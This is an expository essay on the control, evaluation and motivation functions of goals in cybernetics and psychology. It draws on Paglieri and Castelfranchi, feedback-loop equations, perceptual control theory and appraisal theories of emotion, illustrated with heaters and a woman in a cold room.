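# The control, evaluation and motivation functions of goals

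## What a goal is, and the three jobs it does

A goal is an internal representation of a state of the world that can guide an agent's behaviour towards realising that state. Psychologists, philosophers and engineers often mean different things by the word. An engineer may mean the temperature at which a thermostat holds a room. A psychologist may mean the standard a student uses when she judges her exam result disappointing, and someone who asks why a man crossed the road usually wants to know what he wanted. Fabio Paglieri and Cristiano Castelfranchi (2008), in *More than control freaks*, argued that the notion of a goal conflates three functional roles, which they named control, evaluation and motivation.

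Paglieri and Castelfranchi, who both worked at the Italian National Research Council in Rome, published their piece as a two-page commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints a long article together with short replies from other researchers. They were replying to *The shared circuits model (SCM)*, in which the philosopher Susan Hurley proposed that mechanisms for controlling movement could also make imitation, deliberation and the understanding of other minds possible. They objected that she had treated goals only as targets for control. They set out their own distinction in a single paragraph, with one sentence for each function and no experiment to support it. They credited it to a 1943 paper by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow and a 1960 book by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, both early texts of cybernetics, the study of self-regulation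 through feedback. Their citation doesn't establish that either text draws the distinction.

### The definition of a goal

Paglieri and Castelfranchi do not define a goal in the commentary, but they had done so two years before. *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics* (2006) calls it an "anticipatory internal representation of a state of the world" that has both the potential and the function of eventually steering an agent's behaviour towards making that state real.

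The agent must represent the state in some form, though not necessarily in words. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, recalls Miller, Galanter and Pribram's example of someone hammering a nail. The person's goal is a mental image of the nail driven in, which they compare with how the nail looks now.

The representation is also anticipatory, since the state it depicts need not exist yet. But it is a goal only if it helps govern what the person does. A farmer and a bride may both expect rain, though only the farmer has rain as a goal. Castelfranchi made this point against neuroscience in *For a science of layered mechanisms* (2014), arguing that finding the brain anticipating a benefit is not enough to show that the benefit is a goal, because the person may only be predicting it.

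The word "potential" matters because people have many goals that they never pursue. Castelfranchi counts a sunny day as a goal of the person who wants one, even though she can't affect the weather and can only hope. He also counts states that a person takes on from duties, promises and other people's requests. Goals are therefore a wider class than desires. In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) treats desires as the pleasant goals that arise within the agent.

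If the function of a goal is to steer behaviour, it is not obvious what the wish for a sunny day does in a person who has no way to act on it. The likeliest answer is the one Castelfranchi gives in the 2011 slides, that goals are for *potential* action: the person would act on her wish if she ever had a way to. This keeps the definition intact, but it makes guiding behaviour the defining function of a goal and evaluation an additional one. The 2008 commentary lists the three functions without ranking them. The two formulations are compatible, but only the first suggests that one function is more basic than the others.

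### Goals and external functions

Behaviour can serve an end that nobody has in mind. People eat because they are hungry, because they like the food, or because it is dinner time. Eating also supplies them with protein and vitamins, which helps to explain why evolution preserved the behaviour, but people ate long before anyone knew what protein was. Castelfranchi uses this example in *For a science of layered mechanisms* to distinguish two kinds of purposiveness. Ending hunger is a goal of the eater, while supplying protein is an *external function* of eating. An external function is an effect that explains why a behaviour persists, through selection or reinforcement, although the agent does not represent it as a goal.

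This idea is similar to what philosophers of biology call a "selected-effect function", which Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain as the effects that a trait had during natural selection. Castelfranchi's notion is broader because it also includes effects that reinforce a habit within one lifetime, and social effects such as those Adam Smith ascribed to the invisible hand.

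The same effect can be an external function in one person and a goal in another. If one person chooses lentils for their protein and another chooses them because they are cheap, both get protein, but only the first has it as a goal. To tell whether an effect is a goal, an observer has to find out what the agent represents, because the behaviour can achieve the same thing either way.

The word "function" has two senses in this literature. An *external* function requires no goal, whereas the control, evaluation and motivation functions are uses of a state that the agent represents.

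The same distinction applies to machines. Suppose an engineer designs a heating system to hold a room at a set temperature and to burn little fuel. The system contains a temperature setting and compares the room's temperature with it, so Castelfranchi counts that setting as a true goal in the cybernetic sense. Nothing in the system represents low fuel consumption or compares anything with it. He calls this kind of economy a "pseudo-goal" because it describes how the system works and was a goal only for the engineer.

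Habits are a harder case because they often involve an anticipated result. An experienced driver brakes automatically and expects the car to slow down. Castelfranchi denies that this expectation is a goal. Goal-driven braking would look the same to a passenger, but the order of events is different. When a goal drives an action, the agent first compares the goal with the world, finds a mismatch, and then looks for a way to correct it. In a habit, a circumstance triggers the action directly and the expectation accompanies it. When the car slows down, the success strengthens the habit.

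### The three functions in a cold room

Take a woman who is alone in a cold room one winter evening. She wants to be warm, and she wants company.

The control function is a goal's use as a target. Paglieri and Castelfranchi write that goals describe "target-states that determine appropriate adjustments in the agent's behavior". The woman wants the room at 21 degrees and it is at 16, so she turns the heater up. Half an hour later the room is stuffy, so she turns the heater down a little. Each time, the gap between the temperature she wants and the actual temperature determines which way she turns the dial and how far.

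Goals also give her a measure of how "good" or "bad" the world is, which is their evaluation function. She finds the evening bad because the room is cold and nobody is there. (Isolation is the commentary's own example of a situation that an agent appraises negatively.) Paglieri and Castelfranchi add that goals serve as a measure even when the agent is not pursuing them. If the heater breaks and all her friends are away, she can't warm the room or visit anyone, but she still finds the evening bad. Control and evaluation both involve comparing a goal with the present situation, but in control the comparison sets the next adjustment, while in evaluation it produces an appraisal, which the agent may make without acting on it.

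As for motivation, the commentary describes goals as "anticipatory drives for the agent's conduct", which provide "teleological reasons" for doing things or for refraining from them, meaning reasons that lie in the end to be reached. The woman walks out into a street colder than her room because she thinks of an hour in a friend's kitchen. The same prospect explains why she does not start the film she had been saving for the evening. Her low opinion of the evening would not explain the walk by itself, since plenty of people find an evening bad and stay in. Control would not explain it either, because comparing where she is with where her friend lives keeps her on the right streets only once she is already making the trip.

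The commentary's phrasing combines drives and reasons, which philosophers often distinguish. A drive is a cause that pushes an agent to act, while a reason is a consideration that makes the action sensible from the agent's point of view. The difference doesn't matter in the woman's case, because the thought of the kitchen both gets her out of the chair and gives her a reason to go, but it matters more for simpler systems.

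Each of her two goals can do all three jobs. Her wish for warmth could also have motivated her to go out and buy a second heater. Her wish for company also controls her behaviour when she finds her friend's windows dark and turns towards another friend's house.

### Personal and subpersonal goals

The woman herself wants company. Her body is also maintaining its core temperature by shivering and narrowing the blood vessels in her skin, but it would be odd to say that *she* is narrowing them. Philosophers mark this difference with two terms that Daniel Dennett introduced in 1969. A personal-level description ascribes thoughts and actions to the whole person, and a subpersonal one describes a mechanism inside her. Hurley's examples of what persons do are seeing trees, making friends and voting. She divides the subpersonal level into a functional level, which concerns the information a mechanism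 handles, and a neural level, which concerns the tissue that handles it. In her view, subpersonal processes make personal capacities possible but need not share their structure.

Philosophers disagree about exactly where the line between the personal and the subpersonal falls. *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) argues that people are still confused about the distinction, and that the remedy is to apply it primarily to descriptive statements and only derivatively to explanations.

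Paglieri and Castelfranchi hold that all three functions occur at both the personal and subpersonal levels. Their examples of personal goals are desires and intentions, and their subpersonal examples are basic needs, such as nutrition and closeness to others of one's species. They suggest that these needs lead an agent to appraise food on the table as good and isolation as bad, and that the states it appraises as good become candidate targets. This claim matters to their dispute with Hurley because her model describes the functional subpersonal level, and a defender might otherwise have replied that such a model can ignore evaluation and motivation as personal matters.

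One difficulty with the claim is that nutrition has already appeared as an external function of eating. On the authors' own definition, a need counts as a subpersonal goal only if some mechanism represents the needed state. A mechanism that tracks blood sugar and compares it with a preferred level might qualify, but the body's mere dependence on protein would not, however important protein is to survival.

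If we grant that some needs pass this test, the case for subpersonal evaluation is fairly strong. In the commentary's example, the agent does the appraising and the need supplies only the standard. But the evaluation function concerns what a situation is measured against, so a subpersonal standard is enough.

Motivation is more doubtful, because its definition includes both drives and reasons. A mechanism can have something like a drive, but whether it can have a reason is contentious. John McDowell and Jennifer Hornsby, among others, treat explanation by reasons as belonging to persons and not to their parts. Paglieri and Castelfranchi need little argument for subpersonal motivation if it means only that an anticipated state sets a mechanism going. If it means that the mechanism has a reason to act, they would need an argument for that, and their two pages do not contain one.

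### Three functions need not mean three parts

The distinction concerns what goals do, and the definitions leave open how many representations are involved. The woman might have a single representation of a warm room that guides her hand, worsens her mood and gets her out of her chair, or she might have several that usually match.

Naming the three functions also leaves open how the brain carries them out. Julian Kiverstein and Andy Clark, who answered the commentaries after Hurley's death in 2007, stressed that Hurley's model deliberately leaves out how the brain implements each of its layers. They added that scattered brain regions count as one system because of the task they perform together. On that view, evaluation might depend on many regions, and one region might contribute to several functions.

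In another commentary on the same article, the psychologist Stephanie Preston pointed out a drawback of working at this level of abstraction. Hurley's "targets" included both motor goals and life plans, and Preston complained that nothing in the model settled whether reaching for a cup and overthrowing the government use the same neural processes or merely analogous ones. The same complaint applies to the three functions of goals. Turning a dial towards 21 degrees and walking towards a friend's house are both cases of control, but they may have very few mechanisms in common. The definitions also leave open whether control, evaluation and motivation share mechanisms with each other, which experiments would have to determine.

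## Control: acting to reduce the difference from a target

Engineers have long built machines that perform the control function, so it has a more exact theory than evaluation or motivation. That theory entered the debate about purpose through war work. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, and Julian Bigelow, an engineer, had tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Their 1943 essay with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth grew out of that project, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*.

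### Purpose and negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, set out to classify behaviour without looking inside the thing that behaves. They counted as behaviour any change in an object, relative to its surroundings, that an observer can detect from outside. They first asked whether the object supplies the energy for what it does. A thrown stone doesn't, and neither does a soaring bird, which uses energy that stays in the air. If the object does supply the energy, they asked whether an observer can interpret its behaviour as directed at a goal and, if so, whether signals from the goal correct the behaviour while it is under way. They divided behaviour corrected in this way by whether the object responds to where the goal is now or to where it will be. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, but a cat chasing a mouse runs towards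 the place the mouse is heading for. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting the paths of both the target and the stone, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow suggested that humans may differ from other mammals partly in how many such predictions they can combine.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a "final condition" in which an object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. An observer can see this condition, as when a torpedo meets a ship. Castelfranchi instead defines a goal as a representation inside the agent.

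They admitted that "may be interpreted as directed" is a vague test. In its defence they appealed to voluntary action. A woman who lifts a glass of water to her mouth chooses that purpose, but not which muscles to contract or in what order. They thought this explained why physiologists had largely failed to account for voluntary movement by stimulating the motor cortex, since the current drives the outgoing nerves without setting a purpose. They also denied that every machine has a purpose of its own. A target-seeking torpedo has one, but a clock does not, because its movement works towards no final condition, even though people design clocks for a purpose.

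Unlike the clock, the torpedo has feedback from a goal. Engineers already used "feedback" for any arrangement that returns some of a machine's output to its input. In an amplifier, the returned signal can add to the original one, which is positive feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues meant negative feedback, in which the object's remaining distance from its goal controls what it does next and restrains any movement that would overshoot the goal.

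Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet their classification includes purposeful behaviour without feedback. Their example is a snake that strikes at a frog so fast that nothing it sees after starting could change the movement. The two statements are consistent only if one look before the strike counts as the required feedback, in which case the frog's position directs the strike but does not correct it once it has begun.

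Continuous correction is more effective, particularly when the goal moves, but it can go wrong. Suppose a machine steers towards a moving light and swings too far to the left. It then corrects to the right more strongly than before and overshoots again, and the oscillations grow until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and his colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum. Such a patient looks normal at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely and the water spills. From this analogy, they suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

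Scientists had distrusted talk of purpose because a goal lies in the future, and a future state can't cause a present movement. Rosenblueth and his co-authors avoided the problem by redefining teleology as behaviour controlled by negative feedback and leaving causation aside. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter on control theory and behaviour, gives a more direct answer. The system already contains a signal that represents the goal, and the difference between that signal and present conditions drives the action.

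The direct answer requires a representation of the goal inside the system, which the 1943 essay leaves out. Someone can search a house for a key that she left at work. No signals reach her from the key, so it is hard to explain what guides her on the 1943 account. The search makes sense if she compares what she sees in each drawer with her memory of the key.

Yin (2013) makes a harsher criticism in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, arguing that Wiener put the comparator outside the organism and so turned the organism into a device for converting an error signal into movement. According to the milder account in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, Wiener's diagram has the comparator in the right place, and only the target-state comes from outside, as it does in most machines. Yin's criticism goes too far if it is applied to the 1943 essay. The essay defines the error as a difference between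 two states but does not specify where they are compared, because the three men had chosen to ignore internal structure.

### Test, operate, test, exit

Psychologists who did want to describe internal structure also had to explain how knowledge leads to action. Edward Tolman held that a rat in a maze builds up a mental map of it. His critic Edwin Guthrie replied that a map might explain what the rat knows but not what it does, so Tolman's theory left the rat "buried in thought". In *Images and Plans*, the opening chapter of their 1960 book, Miller, Galanter and Pribram agree with Tolman that internal representations are needed but accept Guthrie's objection. They conclude that a theory of behaviour needs something to connect these representations to action.

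In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960) proposed a unit that acts to reduce the difference from a target, called test-operate-test-exit, or TOTE. They offered it as the basic unit of behaviour in place of the reflex arc, the direct path from a stimulus to a response. Their standard example is hammering a nail, which TECFA's *Information Processing Theory (G. Miller)*, a short guide to Miller's work, describes step by step. A carpenter looks at the nail. If its head is flush with the wood, she stops. If it sticks up, she checks whether the hammer is raised, lifts it if necessary, strikes, and looks at the nail again.

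The nail's position after each blow determines whether there will be another, so the plan does not specify a number of blows. Four may be enough in pine and nine in oak. The same plan therefore produces different movements in different conditions, unlike a fixed response to a fixed stimulus. The "operate" phase also contains its own test, of the hammer's position, so one unit can be nested inside another.

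This bridges part of Guthrie's gap. Once the carpenter is hammering, she strikes when the nail doesn't match her image of it. But the unit does not explain why she took up the hammer. Miller and his co-authors treat that separately, under values and intentions. The test in the hammering example also gives only a yes or a no. A careful carpenter taps more gently as the nail nears the surface, and to describe that we need the size of the mismatch.

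### The loop in three equations

Let r be the target-state and p the perceived state. The error e is the difference between them. The system produces an output o in proportion to the error, and the gain k is the amount of output per unit of error. Finally, let d be the value that p would have if the system did nothing. Then:

e = r − p

o = k·e

p = d + o

The comparator performs the subtraction in the first line. The second line describes the part that acts, and the third describes the environment, where the system's output combines with everything else that affects p. Putting the first two into the third gives p = d + k·(r − p). The perceived state appears on both sides because it is at once a cause of the output and a result of it. Collecting the terms in p gives

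p = (d + k·r) / (1 + k)

Suppose a heater has a target of 20 degrees, in a room that would be at 5 degrees without it. The heater's gain is 9, so for each degree of error (the target minus the room temperature), it produces enough warmth to raise the room by 9 degrees. The room settles at 18.5 degrees, where the error of 1.5 degrees produces the 13.5 degrees of warming needed to keep it there.

If the unheated temperature d now falls ten degrees to −5, the room cools by only one degree. It settles at 17.5 degrees, with an error of 2.5 and an output of 22.5. In general, the loop reduces any disturbance to 1/(1 + k) of its size, although it has no outdoor thermometer or forecast. Yin regards this as the great advantage of feedback over systems that calculate the right output in advance, which would need to account for the season, the draughts and the snow on the roof.

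The room stays below 20 degrees in both cases. The error is (r − d)/(1 + k), which is zero only if the room would have been at 20 degrees without the heater. This heater produces warmth only in response to an error, so if the room did reach 20 degrees, the heater's output would drop to zero and the room would cool again.

An engineer can shrink the gap by raising the gain. With k = 99, the room settles at 19.85 degrees. But the equations only describe where the loop settles, and a loop with delays may never do so. Suppose the controller reads the thermometer once an hour and holds its output until the next reading. At 5 degrees the error is 15, so with the original gain of 9 the controller sets its output to 135 degrees of warming, and the room reaches 140. An hour later the error is −120, and it sets its output to 1,080 degrees of cooling. Each swing is nine times as large as the one before.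 No real heater could do this, but the machine that keeps overshooting the light follows the same pattern. Damping can prevent these swings. If the controller moves its output only a twentieth of the way towards the calculated value each hour, the room covers half the remaining distance to 18.5 degrees each hour.

To remove the gap altogether, the controller has to integrate the error, which means adding it up over time. Let it add half of the current error to its output every hour:

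next output = present output + 0.5·e

The room starts at 18.5 degrees, with the heater's output at 13.5. The error of 1.5 raises the output to 14.25 and the room to 19.25. An hour later they are at 14.625 and 19.625. The output keeps changing as long as any error remains, so the loop can settle only at zero error, with the room at 20 and the output at 15. The accumulated total of past errors then keeps the heater running at 15, although there is no current error. When the cold weather arrives, an error reappears, and the output climbs until it reaches 25 and the room is back at 20.

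### Controlling what one perceives

In the 1950s, William Powers, a physicist and electrical engineer, began working with the physicist Robert Clark and the clinical psychologist Robert McFarland on a theory of human behaviour based on loops of this kind. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) blamed four blunders for delaying the revolution in psychology that cybernetics had seemed likely to bring. Critics dismissed control theory as a mere analogy with machines. Researchers failed to describe control from the behaving system's point of view, misidentified the signals and functions when they applied the engineers' model, and concentrated on people operating machines while describing the people in conventional terms.

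He states his own claim in the title of his 1973 book, *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. Technically, to control a variable is to keep it at or near a specified value in spite of disturbances. By that definition, the heater controls the temperature at its sensor but not its own output. When the weather got colder, the temperature changed by one degree while the output rose from 13.5 to 22.5. If the output had stayed at 13.5, the room would have ended up at 8.5 degrees. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* gives the example of a car's cruise control. Someone who knows that it is set to 65 miles per hour can predict how long a journey will take but not how much fuel the car will use, because that depends on the hills and the wind.

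"Perception" here means the signal the sensor delivers, and implies no awareness. This signal can differ from what it measures. If the thermometer reads three degrees too high, an integrating controller set to 20 degrees will hold the reading at 20 and the room at 17.

The human case raises an obvious objection. A driver who watches her speedometer wants to keep to the speed limit, and doesn't care about the needle for its own sake. If she learns that the speedometer reads five miles per hour too low, she will slow down, even though the needle is where she had been keeping it. Powers could answer that she was always controlling a more complex perception, which combines the needle's position with her beliefs about the speedometer. That may be right, but if defenders can always name another perception after the event, his claim risks explaining any behaviour at all. They need a way to find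 out beforehand which perception a person controls.

### Finding out what a system controls

One can't find this out by correlating what an organism perceives with what it does. A standard laboratory tracking task shows why. A person moves a handle to keep a cursor on a mark, while a computer adds a disturbance that the person can't see. The cursor's position is the handle's position plus the disturbance, just as the room's temperature was the heater's output plus the weather. If the person behaves like an ideal integrating controller and the disturbance is a sine wave, the correlation between each pair of variables depends only on q, the angular frequency of the disturbance divided by the rate at which the controller adds up error.

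| Pair of variables | Predicted correlation | With q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Handle and disturbance | −1/√(1 + q²) | −0.995 |
| Cursor and disturbance | q/√(1 + q²) | 0.10 |
| Cursor and handle | 0 | 0 |

These figures are predictions from the equations, not measurements. A real person has a reaction time and an unsteady hand, so real correlations would be noisier.

The handle's position almost perfectly mirrors a disturbance that the person can't see, but has no correlation with the position of the cursor, which is the only thing the person can see. This is because the cursor's distance from the mark sets the handle's speed rather than its position. The handle moves fastest when the cursor is furthest from the mark and stops for a moment when the cursor crosses it, so the correlation between their positions cancels out over a full cycle. An experimenter who treated the cursor as the stimulus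 and the handle as the response would conclude that the cursor had no effect on the handle. But if she hid the cursor, the handle would no longer mirror the disturbance.

Yin draws a stronger conclusion, that it is impossible to find a function relating a thermostat's input to its output. This is false for the simple proportional heater, whose output is always 9 times (20 − p). Anyone with a good enough thermometer could discover this by plotting the output against p. The function is hard to find in practice because good control keeps p almost constant, and small measurement errors hide its variation. The function also changes with the target, and with an integrating controller the present input alone does not determine the present output.

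Yin's point about disturbances holds up better. If a man keeps his umbrella upright in a gusty wind, the activity of his arm muscles will correlate closely with the wind. Yin argues that, despite this correlation, no pathway in the man's nervous system turns wind into muscle contraction. The man perceives the umbrella, which the wind and his arm push in opposite directions. The equations support this argument, because when the gain is large, the output is very nearly r − d, whatever the exact value of k. The relation between disturbance and behaviour then depends on the target and the environment, and reveals very little about the organism's internal workings.

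Followers of Powers therefore use a procedure called the test for the controlled variable. The experimenter guesses which variable the organism is controlling, calculates how far a disturbance would move it if the organism did nothing, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves as far as she calculated, she discards the guess. If it moves much less, she checks that the organism's actions are opposing the disturbance and that the opposition stops when the organism can no longer perceive the variable. In the heater example, she would predict a fall of ten degrees and observe a fall of one.

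The extra checks are meant to rule out passive stability. A marble at the bottom of a bowl also returns to its place after a push. In *Goal-directedness*, an online encyclopedia entry on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn explain that the marble rolls back without effort, whereas a control system has to act to maintain a state that would not otherwise last.

An experiment using this procedure could settle the dispute about the driver. If the experimenter secretly adjusted the speedometer to read ten per cent too high, a driver who controls the reading would slow down. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* mentions a musician with absolute pitch who said she could hold her speed by the note of the engine. If she was driving that way, her speed would not change.

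The test has limits, as the behavior of a fly shows. When a striped drum rotates around a fly, the fly turns with it. A textbook by Jeffrey Camhi treats the "slip speed", the difference between the drum's rotation and the fly's, as the error signal that causes the turning. Yin replies that the slip is what the fly perceives and controls, with a target of zero. But if r is zero, then e is −p, and the two descriptions predict the same turning. Their predictions would differ only if the fly's target could change, for instance when it turns of its own accord. Camhi also thought it a surprising feature of the loop that the fly can never quite keep up with the drum, but this is the same kind of gap that the heater left at 18.5 degrees.

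### Anticipatory classifiers

So when a target never changes, control looks very like a rule that ties a response to a stimulus. A frog with a severed spinal cord wipes acid off its skin, and an observer can describe this either as a reflex or, with Yin, as a loop whose target for irritation is close to zero. Castelfranchi thinks that much human behaviour really does run on rules, of a kind that includes a prediction. His "anticipatory classifier" has the form

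condition → action + expectation

The driver who brakes out of habit is an example. The expected result is often a sensation.

Goals and classifiers both involve a comparison with the world, and both can succeed or fail. A goal's comparison comes before the action and prompts it, whereas a classifier's comes afterwards and affects only later occasions. A cook who salts the pasta water by habit will salt it even if her husband has just done so, but a cook who salts it only if she tastes it and finds it bland will leave it alone.

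Castelfranchi uses the idea to explain why conditioned behaviour looks intentional. Someone with social anxiety may keep avoiding parties because relief follows each time, and she may even expect it. He suggests that the expected relief sustains the avoidance but is not her aim. He offers this as a guess, noting that he is not a clinical psychologist.

The two mechanisms also work together. A learner driver decides to stop at each red light. After some years she stops automatically, but she has to decide again when an ambulance sounds its siren behind her. Even a fully intended action consists mostly of automatic parts. A man who means to open a door does not separately intend to bend his fingers, pull, and shift his feet.

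A household thermostat is harder to classify. Many could be fully described by two rules, such as turning on below 19 degrees and turning off above 21. But a thermostat can still be called a control system because its target is a separate setting. Turning the dial to 16 moves both switching points, whereas unconnected rules would have to be rewritten one at a time. Even so, the thermostat has only part of what Castelfranchi describes. It compares before it acts, but it has only one action available and so nothing to search for, whereas a person who wants to be warm can light a fire if the boiler fails.

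### Where the target comes from

Given r, d and k, the three equations determine everything else, and they work as well for a target of 12 degrees as for one of 20. In a machine, a user usually sets r, for example by pressing a button on the cruise control or turning the dial on the thermostat. A person's target can't be set this way. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* points out that a driver whose passenger asks him to slow down may do so, or may speed up to annoy her.

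Powers answered that in a living thing the target of one loop is the output of another loop above it, which leaves open where the highest targets come from. Yin places at the top the variables that an organism must keep within limits to stay alive, such as body temperature and blood glucose, each with its own innate control system. For blood pressure, he identifies the target with the built-in firing rate of certain neurons in the brainstem. Principia Cybernetica Web attributes such targets to natural selection, since lineages without them died out.

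That is a plausible origin for a body temperature of about 37 degrees, but it explains less about why the woman in the cold room set her heater to 21. She could have kept her body just as warm at 15 degrees in a thick coat, and the equations would have described the heater equally well at either setting.

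## Evaluation: measuring how good or bad a situation is

The woman set her heater to 21 degrees because she prefers a room at 21 degrees to one at 15. According to Paglieri and Castelfranchi, people set most of their targets themselves, and they can do this because their goals also have an evaluation function.

### What evaluation adds to an error signal

A heater's error has a direction. An error of +3 means that the room is three degrees too cold, and −3 means that it is three degrees too hot. The heater has to distinguish the two to work, but the woman may find them equally unpleasant, so an evaluation can ignore the direction. However, an evaluation also has to compare a shortfall in warmth with a shortfall in something else, which the error can't do. To compare being three degrees too cold with having one friend too few, we need to know how much each matters to her.

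Paglieri and Castelfranchi give no formula, but a simple one makes the idea more exact:

v = −Σ w·|x − x*|

For each goal, x is the present state and x* is the state the agent wants. The vertical bars give the size of the gap between them, regardless of direction, and the weight w is how much each unit of that gap matters. Σ means adding up the results for all of the agent's goals. The minus sign makes v fall as things get worse.

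Suppose the room has reached 18 degrees, 3 degrees below what the woman wants. With a weight of 1, this contributes −3 to the evening's score. She also wants one visitor and has none, which contributes −10 with a weight of 10, so the total is −13. The heater is reducing only the smaller loss, and even if it warms the room to 21 degrees, the score will still be −10. A visit from a friend would raise the score to −3 with no change in temperature. If the friend left the front door open and the room cooled by another 4 degrees, the score would be −7, still better than the −10 for a warm evening alone.

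The heater's gain differs from a weight, although both multiply a shortfall. An engineer can raise the gain from 9 to 99 without making warmth any more important to anyone. And when an agent can do nothing about a goal, her gain is zero, but the weight may be as large as ever.

The formula is crude. It treats losses as independent, although being cold may be worse for someone who is also alone, and it leaves the source of the weights unspecified. Its highest possible value is zero, so it can represent an evening with nothing wrong but not a delightful one.

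### Goals that nobody is pursuing

Some goals have a weight even though the agent is doing nothing to achieve them. Castelfranchi calls these passive goals. Some, like the wish for a sunny day, are outside the agent's control. Others require the agent not to act, as when a father who wants his daughter to tie her shoelaces by herself refrains from tying them for her.

The father's case doesn't separate evaluation from control, because his goal still governs his behaviour. He is holding himself back, and if he notices his hand moving towards the shoe he will stop it. The example of the sunny day does separate them. Someone who has planned a picnic and wakes to rain finds the morning bad, even though nothing she does or refrains from doing will reduce the rain. She may move the picnic indoors, but that serves a different goal, having lunch with her friends.

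Paglieri and Castelfranchi conclude that Hurley's comparator needs an extra capacity, to register a mismatch without acting on it. This requirement is weak by itself. An ordinary thermostat with a broken boiler can still register that the room is too cold without warming it, but it would be odd to call this an evaluation, because nothing else in the system uses the result. The picnicker, however, can weigh the rain against the rest of her day, feel gloomy about it, and remember it when she next plans an outing. A mismatch becomes an evaluation when it can enter into such comparisons, so the weights in the formula distinguish evaluation from control better than the absence of action does.

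### The form of the standard

The formula also assumes that each goal is a single state, such as a room at 21 degrees. Principia Cybernetica Web describes two more general forms. A goal can be a set of acceptable states, as with human body temperature, which must stay between roughly 35 and 40 degrees. It can also be a gradient, the most general form, which ranks states as better or worse and need not mark any as the target.

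The form determines what counts as an improvement. Suppose a man has to pay £1,000 in rent on Friday, and each pound has a weight of 1.

| His standard | £800 in the bank | £1,000 in the bank | £1,500 in the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly £1,000 | −200 | 0 | −500 |
| At least £1,000 | −200 | 0 | 0 |
| The more the better | 800 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

If his standard were a single state, he would think an extra £500 made his situation worse. That makes no sense for money, though it does for extra salt in a soup. If his standard were a set of acceptable states, he would be indifferent to the extra money. He would be pleased to have it only if his standard were a gradient. To fit a set into the formula, we measure the distance to the nearest acceptable state, which is zero for any state inside the set. To fit a gradient, we have to drop x* and score each state directly.

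A gradient has no target state from which to subtract the present one, so control becomes a continual search for something better. Gradients also fit awkwardly with the definition of a goal as a representation of a state of the world, since a man who always wants more money may have no particular balance in mind. Saying that he represents an ordering of states stretches the definition.

A standard can also be something to get away from. Higgins (1998) credits the American psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier with distinguishing positive reference values, which a system approaches, from negative ones, which it moves away from. A walker who meets a bull in a field is better off the further she is from it. If 100 metres is far enough, her standard is the set of places at least 100 metres from the bull. She can use this standard to evaluate any spot in the field, but it doesn't determine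 which way she should run.

### From a goal to an emotion

Evaluations often come with feelings. According to appraisal theories of emotion, this is because a person's emotion depends on how she judges an event in relation to what matters to her. Paglieri and Castelfranchi cite two books in this tradition, *The Emotions* by Nico Frijda (1986) and *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* by Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins (1988).

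Suppose a friend has promised to visit the woman at eight, and at seven he sends a message to cancel. She first works out that she will now spend the evening alone, then compares this with what she cares about, which Frijda calls her "concerns". On his account, an event that bears on none of a person's concerns arouses no emotion. The cancellation goes against her wish for company, so she finds it undesirable. In the formula, she had expected an evening at −3 and now faces one at −13.

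According to Ortony, Clore and Collins, she feels disappointment because she had hoped for the visit. If she had been dreading it, the same message would have brought relief. If she thinks her friend cancelled out of laziness, she also judges his action against a standard of conduct, and her disapproval combines with her displeasure at the cancellation to produce anger. Frijda adds that she considers what she can do about the situation and how urgent it is. He sees the emotion as largely a change in her readiness to act, such as an urge to ring her friend and complain, or to give up on the evening and go to bed.

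The evaluation function requires only the step at which she compares the event with her wish. The value of v at that step does not determine what she feels, because a woman who never had any plans is also at −13 and has no reason to be disappointed. Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues (1997) found a similar pattern with money in *Decision Affect Theory*. In two experiments on risky options, people's feelings about a monetary outcome depended on its value, its probability and what they might have received instead. Unexpected outcomes had more emotional impact than expected ones, and an outcome was less pleasant if the alternative had been better. So emotions depend on how a situation compares with the agent's goals and with what she expected or narrowly missed.

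Feelings can also influence beliefs. Castelfranchi notes that someone may treat her own fear as evidence of danger. Believing in the danger then makes her more afraid, which seems to confirm the belief, and he thinks a panic attack can build up in this way. Her fear is then no longer a good measure of her situation, which may not have changed.

### Feeling as a measure of progress

In 1990, Carver and Scheier proposed instead that feeling tracks how fast a discrepancy shrinks. Mak (2014), in *Velocity Feedback*, explains that their theory has two loops. The first acts to reduce the distance between the agent and the goal. The second monitors how fast the first does this, and its target-state is an acceptable rate of progress. If s is the actual rate and s* the acceptable one, the feeling is proportional to s − s*. Progress at the acceptable rate feels neutral, slower progress feels bad, and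 faster progress feels good.

Two students each consider three pages a day an acceptable rate for writing a thesis. Anna has 10 pages left and is writing one a day. Ben has 100 pages left and is writing five a day. If each missing page has a weight of 1, Anna is at −10 and Ben is at −100, so she is much better off by distance. She is worse off by rate, because she is writing two pages a day fewer than the acceptable rate and he is writing two more. Carver and Scheier would expect her to feel worse than he does. They would also expect her to work harder and him to ease off, because the feeling serves as the error signal of the second loop.

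The acceptable rate can come from several sources. Carver and Scheier's 1998 book, *On the Self-Regulation of Behavior*, mentions deadlines, competition with other people, and a person's own timetable for her career. A medical student who learns something every day still falls short if she learns more slowly than her programme requires. But a required rate affects her feelings only if she has adopted it as her own.

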